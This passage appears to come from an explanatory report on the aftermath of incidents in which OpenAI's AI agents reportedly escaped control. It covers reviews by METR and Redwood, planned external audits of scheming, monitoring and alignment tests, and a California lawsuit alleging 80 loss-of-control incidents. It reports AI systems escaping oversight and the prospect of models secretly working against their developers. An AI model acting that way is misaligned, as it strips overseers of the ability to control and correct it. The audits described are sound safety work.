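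Outside checks have so far focused on other things. METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved in July. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of that investigation even more alarming than its results. OpenAI has since agreed to give four organisations access to its internal models and systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

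Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. These projects, which have not yet reported, may show whether OpenAI would notice another escape. However, ITPro does not describe any of them as a test of the new network layers or supporting services.

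California has also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The case could make more evidence about the company's systems public, but the state has not yet proved its claims.
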